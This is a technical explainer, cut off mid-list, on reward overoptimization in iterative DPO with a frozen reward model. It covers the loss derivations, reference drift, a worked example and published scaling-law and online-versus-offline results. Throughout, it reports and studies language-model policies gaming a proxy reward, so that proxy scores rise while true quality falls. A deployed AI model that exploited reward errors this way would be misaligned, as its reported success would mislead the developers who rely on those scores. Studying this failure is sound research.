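# Reward overoptimization in iterative DPO with a frozen reward model

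## How iterative DPO uses a frozen reward model, and how it can go wrong

Iterative direct preference optimization (iterative DPO) trains a language model over several rounds on comparisons between its own answers. In each round, the current model generates several answers to every prompt, a reward model scores them, and the language model trains on pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. The reward model is a network, trained earlier on preference comparisons, that gives each answer a single number. It is called frozen if its weights stay the same through all rounds.

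Freezing the reward model keeps the method cheap because nobody has to collect new human judgements between rounds. But the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, changes every round while the reward model stays the same. After enough rounds, the policy may write answers that the reward model scores very highly but that people would find no better than before, or worse. Much of the reason is the mathematics of the loss.

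### Preference pairs, the reward model and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser). Developers collect pairs because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

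P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

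The policy should then produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from where it started. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for distance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β, the DPO beta, sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate,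 and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The best policy reweights the reference model's answers so that each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β).

Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the gap. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs:

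L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

This is the DPO loss, and β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. The step is large while the implicit reward is higher for y_l than for y_w, and it shrinks as the implicit reward of y_w rises above that of y_l. DPO is the best known of the direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Others include IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC.

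Iterative DPO thus involves two rewards, the explicit one that labels the pairs and the implicit one inside the policy. A developer could drop the explicit model and rank answers by the implicit reward alone. However, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward was about 3% less accurate on average than the explicit one when the test data differed from the training data. This is one reason to keep a separate reward model.

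### One round, step by step

With a frozen reward model, a round goes as follows.

1. For each prompt in a batch, sample K answers from the current policy.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Make the highest-scoring answer y_w and the lowest-scoring one y_l, and discard the rest.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, either alone or together with the pairs from earlier rounds.
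5. Start the next round from the new policy, with the reference model either held fixed or replaced by that policy.

The name "Iterative DPO" comes from Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, a Meta paper mainly about a different loss, the pairwise cringe loss. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference pairs. They then sampled four answers from it for each of a set of new prompts, used a fixed reward model from the AlpacaFarm benchmark to pick the best and worst, and trained once more on the old and new pairs together. An automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci-003 in 50.2% of cases after ordinary DPO and in 53.6% after the second round.

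Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe for this approach in *RLHF Workflow*. Most open-source projects could not afford human feedback, so the team replaced it with a reward model trained on open preference data. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each on an 8-billion-parameter model, sampled half the answers at a higher temperature for variety, and discarded pairs whose two answers were the same. They measured the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, adjusted statistically for answer length. The win rate was 10.2% before preference training, 22.5% after DPO on a fixed dataset and 31.3% after iterative DPO. The last step of the recipe is to choose the policy that does best on a validation set, which need not be the one from the final round.

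Results like these explain why iterative DPO became popular. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that most findings favour iterative variants over training on a fixed dataset.

The recipes differ in step 5. Dong and colleagues start each round from the latest policy but keep the original model as the reference throughout. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the other practice, in which each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, so any damage from noisy labels carries over into the next round's objective.

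### Gold standard and overoptimization

The reward model's score can rise without the answers improving, because the model only approximates quality. Researchers therefore also call it the proxy. To check whether the proxy is still accurate, they compare it with a second measure that they treat as the truth, called the gold standard. This can be a panel of people, a strong judge model, a known formula in a synthetic task, or a larger reward model.

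*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy, easily check the policy's gold score at any point, and fit curves to the score's rise and later fall. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection rather than DPO, but they kept the proxy frozen during optimization. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold reward model is not the same as human intent, and that such an experiment cannot detect errors that human labellers would make.

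Overoptimization occurs when too much optimization against the proxy hurts the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, so a plateau in the true reward does not count. When Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO with a fixed reward model on a 2-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.09% after ordinary DPO to 13.56% after one further iteration and 13.86% after the next. On these numbers alone, a developer might skip the last iteration to save compute, since it added only 0.30 percentage points, but would have no evidence of overoptimization because the win rate did not fall.

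### Why replacing the reference model makes the policy drift

The closed-form solution above shows where repeated rounds lead under ideal conditions. Suppose that training in each round reaches the optimum of the DPO loss, and that the new policy then becomes the reference model. Write π₀ for the starting policy and r for the frozen reward model's score. The first round gives

π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

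where ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant left out. The second round applies the same reweighting to π₁:

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β)

After T rounds the exponent has grown to T·r(x, y)/β:

π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(T·r(x, y)/β)

This is the policy that a single round would have produced with β divided by T, the number of rounds. For example, running five such rounds with β set to 0.1 gives the same policy as running one round with β set to 0.02.

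*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves the one-round step as a lemma about iterative DPO. The T-round form appears in Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, and in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026). The last two study reinforcement learning with automatic correctness checks rather than a learned reward model, but the algebra carries over because all the methods share the same penalised objective.

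If the reference stays fixed at π₀, the exponent does not grow from round to round. Every round has the same target, proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and fresh pairs only help the policy reach it. That target may still be bad. If β is small enough, a single round can overoptimize a faulty proxy as much as many rounds at a larger β.

Besides exact training, the result assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the higher-scoring answer usually wins but sometimes loses. It also assumes that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in a pair. Under these conditions, the optimum does not depend on which answers the policy samples. When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum can depend on the sampling.

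*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses that more general case, mainly for IPO, with parallel results for DPO. The reference model is an adjustable blend of a fixed base model and the current policy. If the reference is the current policy alone and the preferences have a consistent order, the advantages of better-ranked answers add up each round until the top-ranked answer has all the probability. Keeping some of the base model in the blend prevents exact collapse, but sufficiently aggressive updates can bring the policy arbitrarily close to it. Chen, He and colleagues also simulated the process on 4,924 preference tables, each covering four answers to a prompt from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data. The policies lost nearly all their variety as the reference followed the policy more closely. These simulations updated only the probabilities of the four answers and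 did not train a language model.

This drift can be helpful when the reward is accurate, because it puts more weight on the reward. Zhang and Zhang used an automatic check of mathematical answers, which is about as reliable as a reward gets. Replacing the reference at regular intervals raised their average score on five mathematics benchmarks to 46.58, compared with 32.96 with a fixed reference. But a learned reward model misjudges some answers, and the factor T multiplies its errors along with its correct judgments.

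### A worked example with three answers

A constructed example shows how this becomes overoptimization. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting policy gives them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −3. The reward model correctly scores B above A but badly overrates C, which the starting policy almost never gives. In this example, β is 1, and each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

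Label accuracy in the table is the share of pairs from the current policy that the reward model and the gold standard rank the same way, excluding pairs of identical answers. The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting policy in nats.

| Rounds | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Label accuracy | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 96% | 0 |
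| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 84% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 48% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.28 | −0.34 | 12% | 1.30 |

The first round improves the policy by moving probability from A to B, while C is still too rare to matter. From the second round on, the true value falls, and by the third round the policy is worse than it was before training. The proxy score rises by about 0.29 in each of the three rounds, so someone who watched only that score would not notice the decline.

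Label accuracy falls from 96% to 12% even though the reward model still ranks the three answers exactly as it did at the start. At first nearly all the mixed pairs compare A with B, which it ranks correctly, but by the third round most compare B with C, which it ranks incorrectly. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on which policy's answers it is ranking, and its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy in round three.

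Tracking KL divergence only from each round's own reference model can also mislead a developer. In the example, this distance is about the same every round, between 0.14 and 0.15 nats, so the policy appears to be making small, steady moves. But its KL divergence from the starting policy grows almost ninefold between the first round and the third.

If the reference stayed fixed at π₀, the policy would remain the one in the round 1 row, with a true value of 0.48, no matter how many rounds followed. This protection depends on β. With the same fixed reference but β set to one third, the optimum is the policy in the round 3 row.

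### Labels that always favour the higher score

Real loops violate the first assumption in step 3. Under Bradley-Terry labelling, B would beat A in 73% of comparisons and lose the other 27%, and those losses keep the gap between their implicit rewards at 1. The recipes above instead always label the top-scored answer as the winner, so they treat a score gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 5.

For a pair that always comes out the same way, the DPO loss is −log σ(z), where z is the gap between the implicit rewards. This loss keeps falling as z grows and has no minimum. If training on such labels ran to convergence, the policy in the example would end with all its probability on C and a true value of −3. Holding the reference fixed would not prevent this, because the fixed target existed only because the lower-scored response sometimes won. In a real run, stopping long before convergence restrains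 the policy. For example, Dong and colleagues train for two passes over the accumulated pairs in each round, at a low learning rate. The formula with T·r/β therefore predicts the direction of the drift fairly well but its speed poorly.

Practitioners may accept one-sided labels to reduce noise. Gao and colleagues used them for their proxies' training pairs after randomly sampled labels gave noisier results. This labelling meant that the proxies' scores no longer matched real probabilities, so the team rescaled the scores afterwards.

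Pairing the best of K answers with the worst pushes in the same direction, and it quickly finds rare answers with inflated scores. In the example, C makes up only 1% of the starting policy's answers, but a batch of eight contains at least one C about 7.7% of the time, and C then becomes the preferred answer in the pair. After one idealised round, C makes up just over 4% of answers, and the chance that a batch contains one rises to 29%.

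The assumption of full coverage also fails, because a few answers per prompt cannot represent everything a language model might write. Answers that never appear in the data get no label. Their probabilities still change as the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on, and the derivation does not predict how.

### Where wrong labels come from

In the example, the reward model was wrong about C by assumption. Real reward models make several kinds of errors, which develop differently over the rounds. Gao and colleagues distinguish them using an existing classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

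The mildest problem is random error in the proxy score. If the proxy score equals the true value plus independent noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for noise that happens to be high, so the true value rises by less than the proxy does. If the true values follow a normal distribution and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range, the true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true value and Z the noise. With equal variances, half of the proxy gain is real. Because this fraction is always positive, noise of this kind cannot by itself make the true value fall. When Gao and colleagues saw gold scores begin to fall, they concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or something besides noise was involved. A frozen reward model also gives the same answer the same error in every round, so more rounds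 do not average the error away.

A second cause is a bias that the reward model has from the beginning. The standard example is length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Dong and colleagues checked for this before training any policy by sampling several answers per prompt from their starting model and correlating length with score. The average correlation was 0.19 for an existing reward model, UltraRM-13B, and 0.06 for their own. Even the smaller correlation could matter when the reference model is updated each round. If part of the score is a small bonus per word, the exponent includes that bonus T times after T rounds, so a preference for length that was too weak to notice in round one becomes strong.

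The reward model can also misjudge answers unlike anything in its training data, because its scores for them are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues expected this cause to account for most of the decline in their gold scores. For example, longer answers may really be better across the range of lengths that the reward model saw in training, but stop being better beyond it. Lin and colleagues distinguish a shift in prompts, when the loop uses questions from a domain that the reward model never trained on, from a shift in responses, when the answers come from a different or updated model. A prompt shift is present from the first round and need not grow, while a response shift grows with every round because the training itself produces it. The response shift can become very large. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier reinforcement learning run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of an answer's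 probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

Developers can detect a length bias before training by testing the reward model on the starting model's own answers. They can then correct for it, for example by subtracting a length penalty from the score. The same test will not reveal errors on answers that the starting model hardly ever writes. In the three-answer example, it would have put the reward model's accuracy at 96%.

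## Measured curves of quality against distance from the reference model

In the three-answer example, the true value peaked after one round and then fell. Researchers look for such a peak in a real model using a method from Gao and colleagues. They save copies of the policy throughout training, measure each copy's KL divergence from the starting model, and plot its gold-standard score against that distance. The position of the peak shows how far the policy can move before a given reward model stops being useful.

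### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues optimized against their frozen proxies with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection samples n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the distribution of answers. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes answers with above-average reward more likely.

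They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Simple formulas then fitted the curves, provided that distance was measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R(d) is the gold score at distance d. The constant a sets the size of the early gains, and b sets how quickly they wear off. In the paper, these constants are α and β, but this β is different from the DPO beta, which a developer chooses before training. The constant b comes from fitting the curve after training and depends on the quality of the proxy.

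Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
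| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |

The best-of-n score peaks at distance d = a/(2b), which one caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. Because KL divergence is d squared, best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times that of its own peak.

The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at very small distances from the reference model, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly, choosing it using data up to n = 1,000 and then checking its predictions up to n = 60,000.

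In the reinforcement learning formula, the distance at which quality peaks grows exponentially with a/b. If a is 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats when b is 0.5 and 20 nats when b is 0.4. In the experiments, a was almost the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore let the policy move much further before quality falls. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

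Gao and colleagues also published the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a reasonable answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single question can be this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

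Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so they compare its effect to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the same holds for DPO, a larger DPO beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model without improving the gold score at a given distance. Replacing the reference model each round weakens this constraint on distance.

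The KL divergence at these peaks is not a reliable limit for DPO, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward model's score, which increases KL divergence without changing measured quality.

The formula also gives an estimate of what freezing the reward model costs. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and that developers train a new reward model for each round. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

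d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a frozen reward model, the term b·log k is missing, so splitting the same distance into more rounds does not improve quality. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that a and b stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances covered in each round can be summed. They did not test it, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

### The same curve for DPO, IPO and SLiC

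In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in training without an explicit reward model. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people had chosen the better summary in each pair. Their policies were Pythia open research models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries, each model trained for one pass over the pairs.

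The team repeated this with three losses and seven values of DPO beta, which makes 63 combinations. The three losses treat z, the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers, differently:

- DPO uses −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the gap grows.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is flat once the gap reaches 1.
- IPO uses (z − 1)², which penalizes a gap above 1 as well as a gap below it.

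The gold standard was GPT-4 Turbo, which compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as smaller values of DPO beta let the policy move further from the reference model. Within single training runs, most policies trained with a small beta did best in the first quarter of the pass through the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse over the rest of the pass as the KL divergence kept growing. Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted which policies were best.

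With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single point on a curve is weak evidence. The hump's recurrence across losses and model sizes is stronger evidence. DPO and SLiC also produced it on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a different dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimization.

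IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC, and it generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same DPO beta. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline in quality. This fits IPO's loss, which, unlike DPO's, has a minimum at a fixed gap between the two answers even when the same answer always wins.

Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest, reached the lowest win rates and began to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues kept the proxy the same while they enlarged the policy. In direct alignment, the policy also contains the implicit reward, so a larger policy brings a better reward with it. In iterative DPO, the explicit reward model stays the same size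 whatever the size of the policy, so the result from Gao and colleagues is probably the better guide to where the peak lies.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their results, using the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d. Since the best-of-n formula is also a quadratic in d, the data support the square root as a measure of distance but do not show which of the two formulas describes DPO. The choice matters beyond the peak, where the quadratic falls faster. Neither formula can hold at very large distances, because both eventually give a negative win rate.

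### Probability that moves to unseen answers

These runs were offline, meaning the preference pairs stayed fixed and no separate reward model scored new answers. The usual explanation, that the policy finds answers a frozen reward model scores too highly, therefore does not apply directly. Rafailov and colleagues propose instead that there are too few pairs to determine the policy.

The loss on a pair depends only on s(y_w) − s(y_l), where s(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. If training lowers both terms by the same amount, the loss stays the same. But probabilities must add up to one, so the lost probability goes to other answers. If those answers appear in no pair, the loss does not depend on which of them receive it.

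The paper represents the comparisons as a matrix with a row for each comparison and a column for every possible combination of prompt and answer. Each row has +1 in the winner's column, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. There are far more columns than rows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, while the whole dataset has 92,000 comparisons. The log-probabilities can therefore change in many directions without changing the difference between the winner's and the loser's in any comparison.

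Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two conflicting preferences. One person prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has compared either with y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the total DPO loss is

−log σ(z) − log σ(−z)

where z is the gap between their implicit rewards. The minimum is at z = 0, which only requires the policy to keep y₁ and y₂ equally likely. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this, and so do (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The paper's extreme case is (0, 0, 1), a policy that always gives the answer that nobody has evaluated.

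The conflict is there to give the DPO loss a finite minimum. With only the preference for y₁ over y₂, the policy could lower both probabilities by the same factor and move the freed probability to y₃ without changing the loss. IPO has the same weakness because its minimum fixes the ratio between y₁ and y₂ but not their total probability.

To test whether training moves probability this way, the team built a small artificial task in which a recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all put a substantial share of the probability on sequences outside the data, often concentrated on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings spread the probability differently, as expected if the loss does not determine where it goes.

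However, preferred answers normally lose some probability during training. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on preferred summaries, so the average of s(y) over them is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy moves. In the summarization runs, win rates first rose as this average fell and declined only later. The account therefore explains how probability can shift to bad answers without the loss revealing it, but it does not predict when quality will peak. Rafailov and colleagues also did not directly measure whether unseen answers caused the decline in the Pythia models.

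### Reweighting old pairs to imitate fresh ones

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the way the DPO loss restrains the policy. Write ρ for s(y_w) − s(y_l). Near the start of training, where ρ is small, the loss is approximately

L ≈ log 2 − (β/2)·E[ρ] + (β²/8)·E[ρ²]

Here β is the DPO beta. The term with E[ρ] makes winners more likely relative to losers. The term with E[ρ²] penalizes large changes in either direction, so it should hold the policy near the reference model.

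Whether it does so depends on who wrote the answers. For two answers y and y′ sampled from the current policy, the gradient of E[ρ²/2], with the samples held fixed, is

E[(s(y) − s(y′)) · (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x))]

The average of ∇log π over a policy's own samples is zero, so the cross terms vanish. The remaining term is 2E[s(y)·∇log π(y|x)], which is twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). With fresh samples, the squared term therefore acts as a KL penalty. With answers from a fixed dataset, the cross terms remain, and the penalty applies only to differences among the dataset's answers. It does not penalize lowering the probabilities of all those answers together, a gap that Rafailov and colleagues found in a different way.

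Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect on a problem with four possible actions. With a large DPO beta, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the true KL penalty. As beta fell towards 0.05, the two gradients quickly diverged and could even become opposed. The squared term therefore fails to restrain the policy when it moves far from the reference model, which is when restraint matters most.

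Their remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. They multiply the loss on each pair by

w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Pairs count for more if the current policy has become more likely to write them. If both answers have become twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4, and if both have become ten times less likely, it gets 0.01. In principle, the weighted loss has the same average as a loss on fresh samples, but each answer's probability ratio is a product over all its tokens, so a few pairs can get enormous weights and make training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias. They report less overoptimization than with other regularized methods, especially when the DPO beta is small.

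The weights cannot add information about answers that are missing from the data. If the policy has moved to such answers, the old pairs get weights close to zero and training on them almost stops. This automatic slowdown may well be useful, but it does not show whether the new answers are good.

Similar weights could be useful in iterative DPO when a developer keeps pairs from earlier rounds. The denominator would be the probability of each pair under the policy that generated it. These weights would adjust for the age of the pairs but would not correct any wrong labels from the frozen reward model.

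### Fresh samples ranked by a frozen proxy

Iterative DPO samples new pairs from the current policy each round. If y₃ in the three-answer example grows to 90% of the policy's answers, 18% of random pairs in the next round will compare it with y₁ or y₂, so it can no longer become more common without being scored. A low score from the reward model will make y₃ less likely, and a high score will reinforce it. Either is possible, because the frozen reward model may not have been trained on anything like y₃.

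In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the quality that online and offline training reach at a given distance from the reference model. They used a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel all the pairs in four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these gold labels. In the online runs, they first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on the gold labels, then used it to rank new pairs from the current policy in every batch. Both sets of runs used the IPO loss and the same fixed reference model.

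The online runs closely resemble iterative DPO with a frozen reward model, except that they use the IPO loss, much shorter rounds of one batch each, and a proxy that reads both answers together and predicts which is better. Reading the answers together introduced a small bias, because the proxy's prediction depended partly on which answer came first. Training easily exploited even this small bias, so the team had the proxy judge each pair in both orders and compared the results.

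On all four datasets, the gold win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, in both online and offline training, so fresh samples did not prevent overoptimization of a fixed proxy. But online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset, most clearly for summarization and helpfulness.

The online policy's advantage is notable because it learned from a proxy that only approximated the gold labels, while the offline policy learned from those labels directly. The comparison also gave offline training more chances to do well, since Tang and colleagues pooled its results over many settings but used only one setting online. Gao and colleagues warned that equal KL divergence may not mean equal optimization, but this objection does not affect a comparison of the curves' peak heights.

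A plausible cause of the decline in the online runs is that the proxy ranked pairs less and less accurately as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Tang and colleagues consider this a partial explanation for the overoptimization. A larger policy still overoptimized. With the same proxy, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a higher peak than the 770-million-parameter one, but at a similar KL divergence. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for reinforcement learning, although each policy size had its own starting model, so the distances are not strictly comparable.

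The team also asked why fresh samples helped. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy saw the same answers and labels, yet on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the chat dataset, however, it came much closer to the online result. In another test, they collected pairs from the strong policy at the end of online training and had the gold model label them. A policy trained on these good answers from the beginning improved only slightly. Data close to what the policy itself was writing at the time helped most.

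A small amount of shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but a large amount did. The pairs in iterative DPO therefore need not come from exactly the current policy, but the question remains how long a round can last before its pairs are too old.

### Longer rounds with online DPO

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) directly varied the length of the rounds in DPO training. They wanted to speed up training by having some processors write new answers while others trained on slightly older ones. They used the same Reddit summarization task, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a smaller, fixed proxy. The smallest policy and proxy each had 410 million parameters. For every prompt, the policy wrote two summaries and the proxy ranked them. The DPO loss compared the policy with its starting model.

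Every run had 256 training steps. The runs differed only in N, the number of batches of answers the policy generated before training on them. With N = 1, the policy always trained on its latest answers. With N = 64, it generated new answers only four times, which amounts to four rounds of iterative DPO with a frozen reward model and a fixed reference model.

Larger values of N generally lowered the gold win rate. DPO was more robust to them than PPO and another reinforcement learning method, and only DPO still learned reasonably well with N = 64. Larger policies were also more robust. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the four-round run finished close to the best result.

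For PPO, the runs with different values of N all lay on the same curve of win rate against distance, and longer rounds only slowed the policy's progress along it. A policy that scores worse after a fixed number of steps may therefore not have reached the peak yet, rather than having passed it. A developer needs to know the distance as well as the score to tell which has happened.

Noukhovitch and colleagues report a trade-off between win rate and distance, but no fall in win rate after a peak. Their runs may have been too short to reach a peak. Tang and colleagues observed the fall, but they used IPO with a refresh after every batch. Neither experiment shows a peak and decline for DPO over long rounds, although together they suggest that one is likely if training continues long enough.

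Another weakness is that they measured distance with perplexity instead of KL divergence. Perplexity is high when the policy's summaries are improbable under the starting model. KL divergence also increases when the summaries become less varied, but perplexity may not. If a policy repeated a few summaries that were already likely under the starting model, its KL divergence would be large while its perplexity stayed low. The previous section showed that repeated rounds can cause this loss of variety.

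A larger reward model reached the same gold win rate at a shorter distance from the reference model, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest, but it did not make long rounds safer. With N = 64, the smallest reward model produced the highest win rate.

Two common ways of making each round more efficient also moved the policy further from the starting model for the same quality. At the two smaller model sizes, training up to three times on each batch raised the win rate for a given number of samples, but the policies drifted further. The other method was to write four summaries per prompt and train only on the best and worst, as many iterative DPO recipes do. The gap between their proxy scores was about twice as large as with two summaries. The policy reached the same gold win rate in half the training steps but ended further from the starting model.

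## How a frozen reward model's rankings lose accuracy as the policy changes

Tang and colleagues suspected that quality fell in their online runs partly because the frozen proxy ranked the policy's newer answers less accurately. To check this, researchers need tasks in which they know the true ranking of any pair the policy writes, so that they can measure label accuracy throughout training. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) did this in *D2PO* for a loop that closely resembles iterative DPO with a frozen reward model.

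### Four tasks with a known true reward

In each of four artificial tasks, a formula gives the true reward:

- **Word Collector.** The policy answers a chat prompt in about 50 words and earns a point for each of 30 common words that it includes. The maximum is therefore 30.
- **Unique Nouns.** The policy earns a point for each different noun in a 50-token answer.
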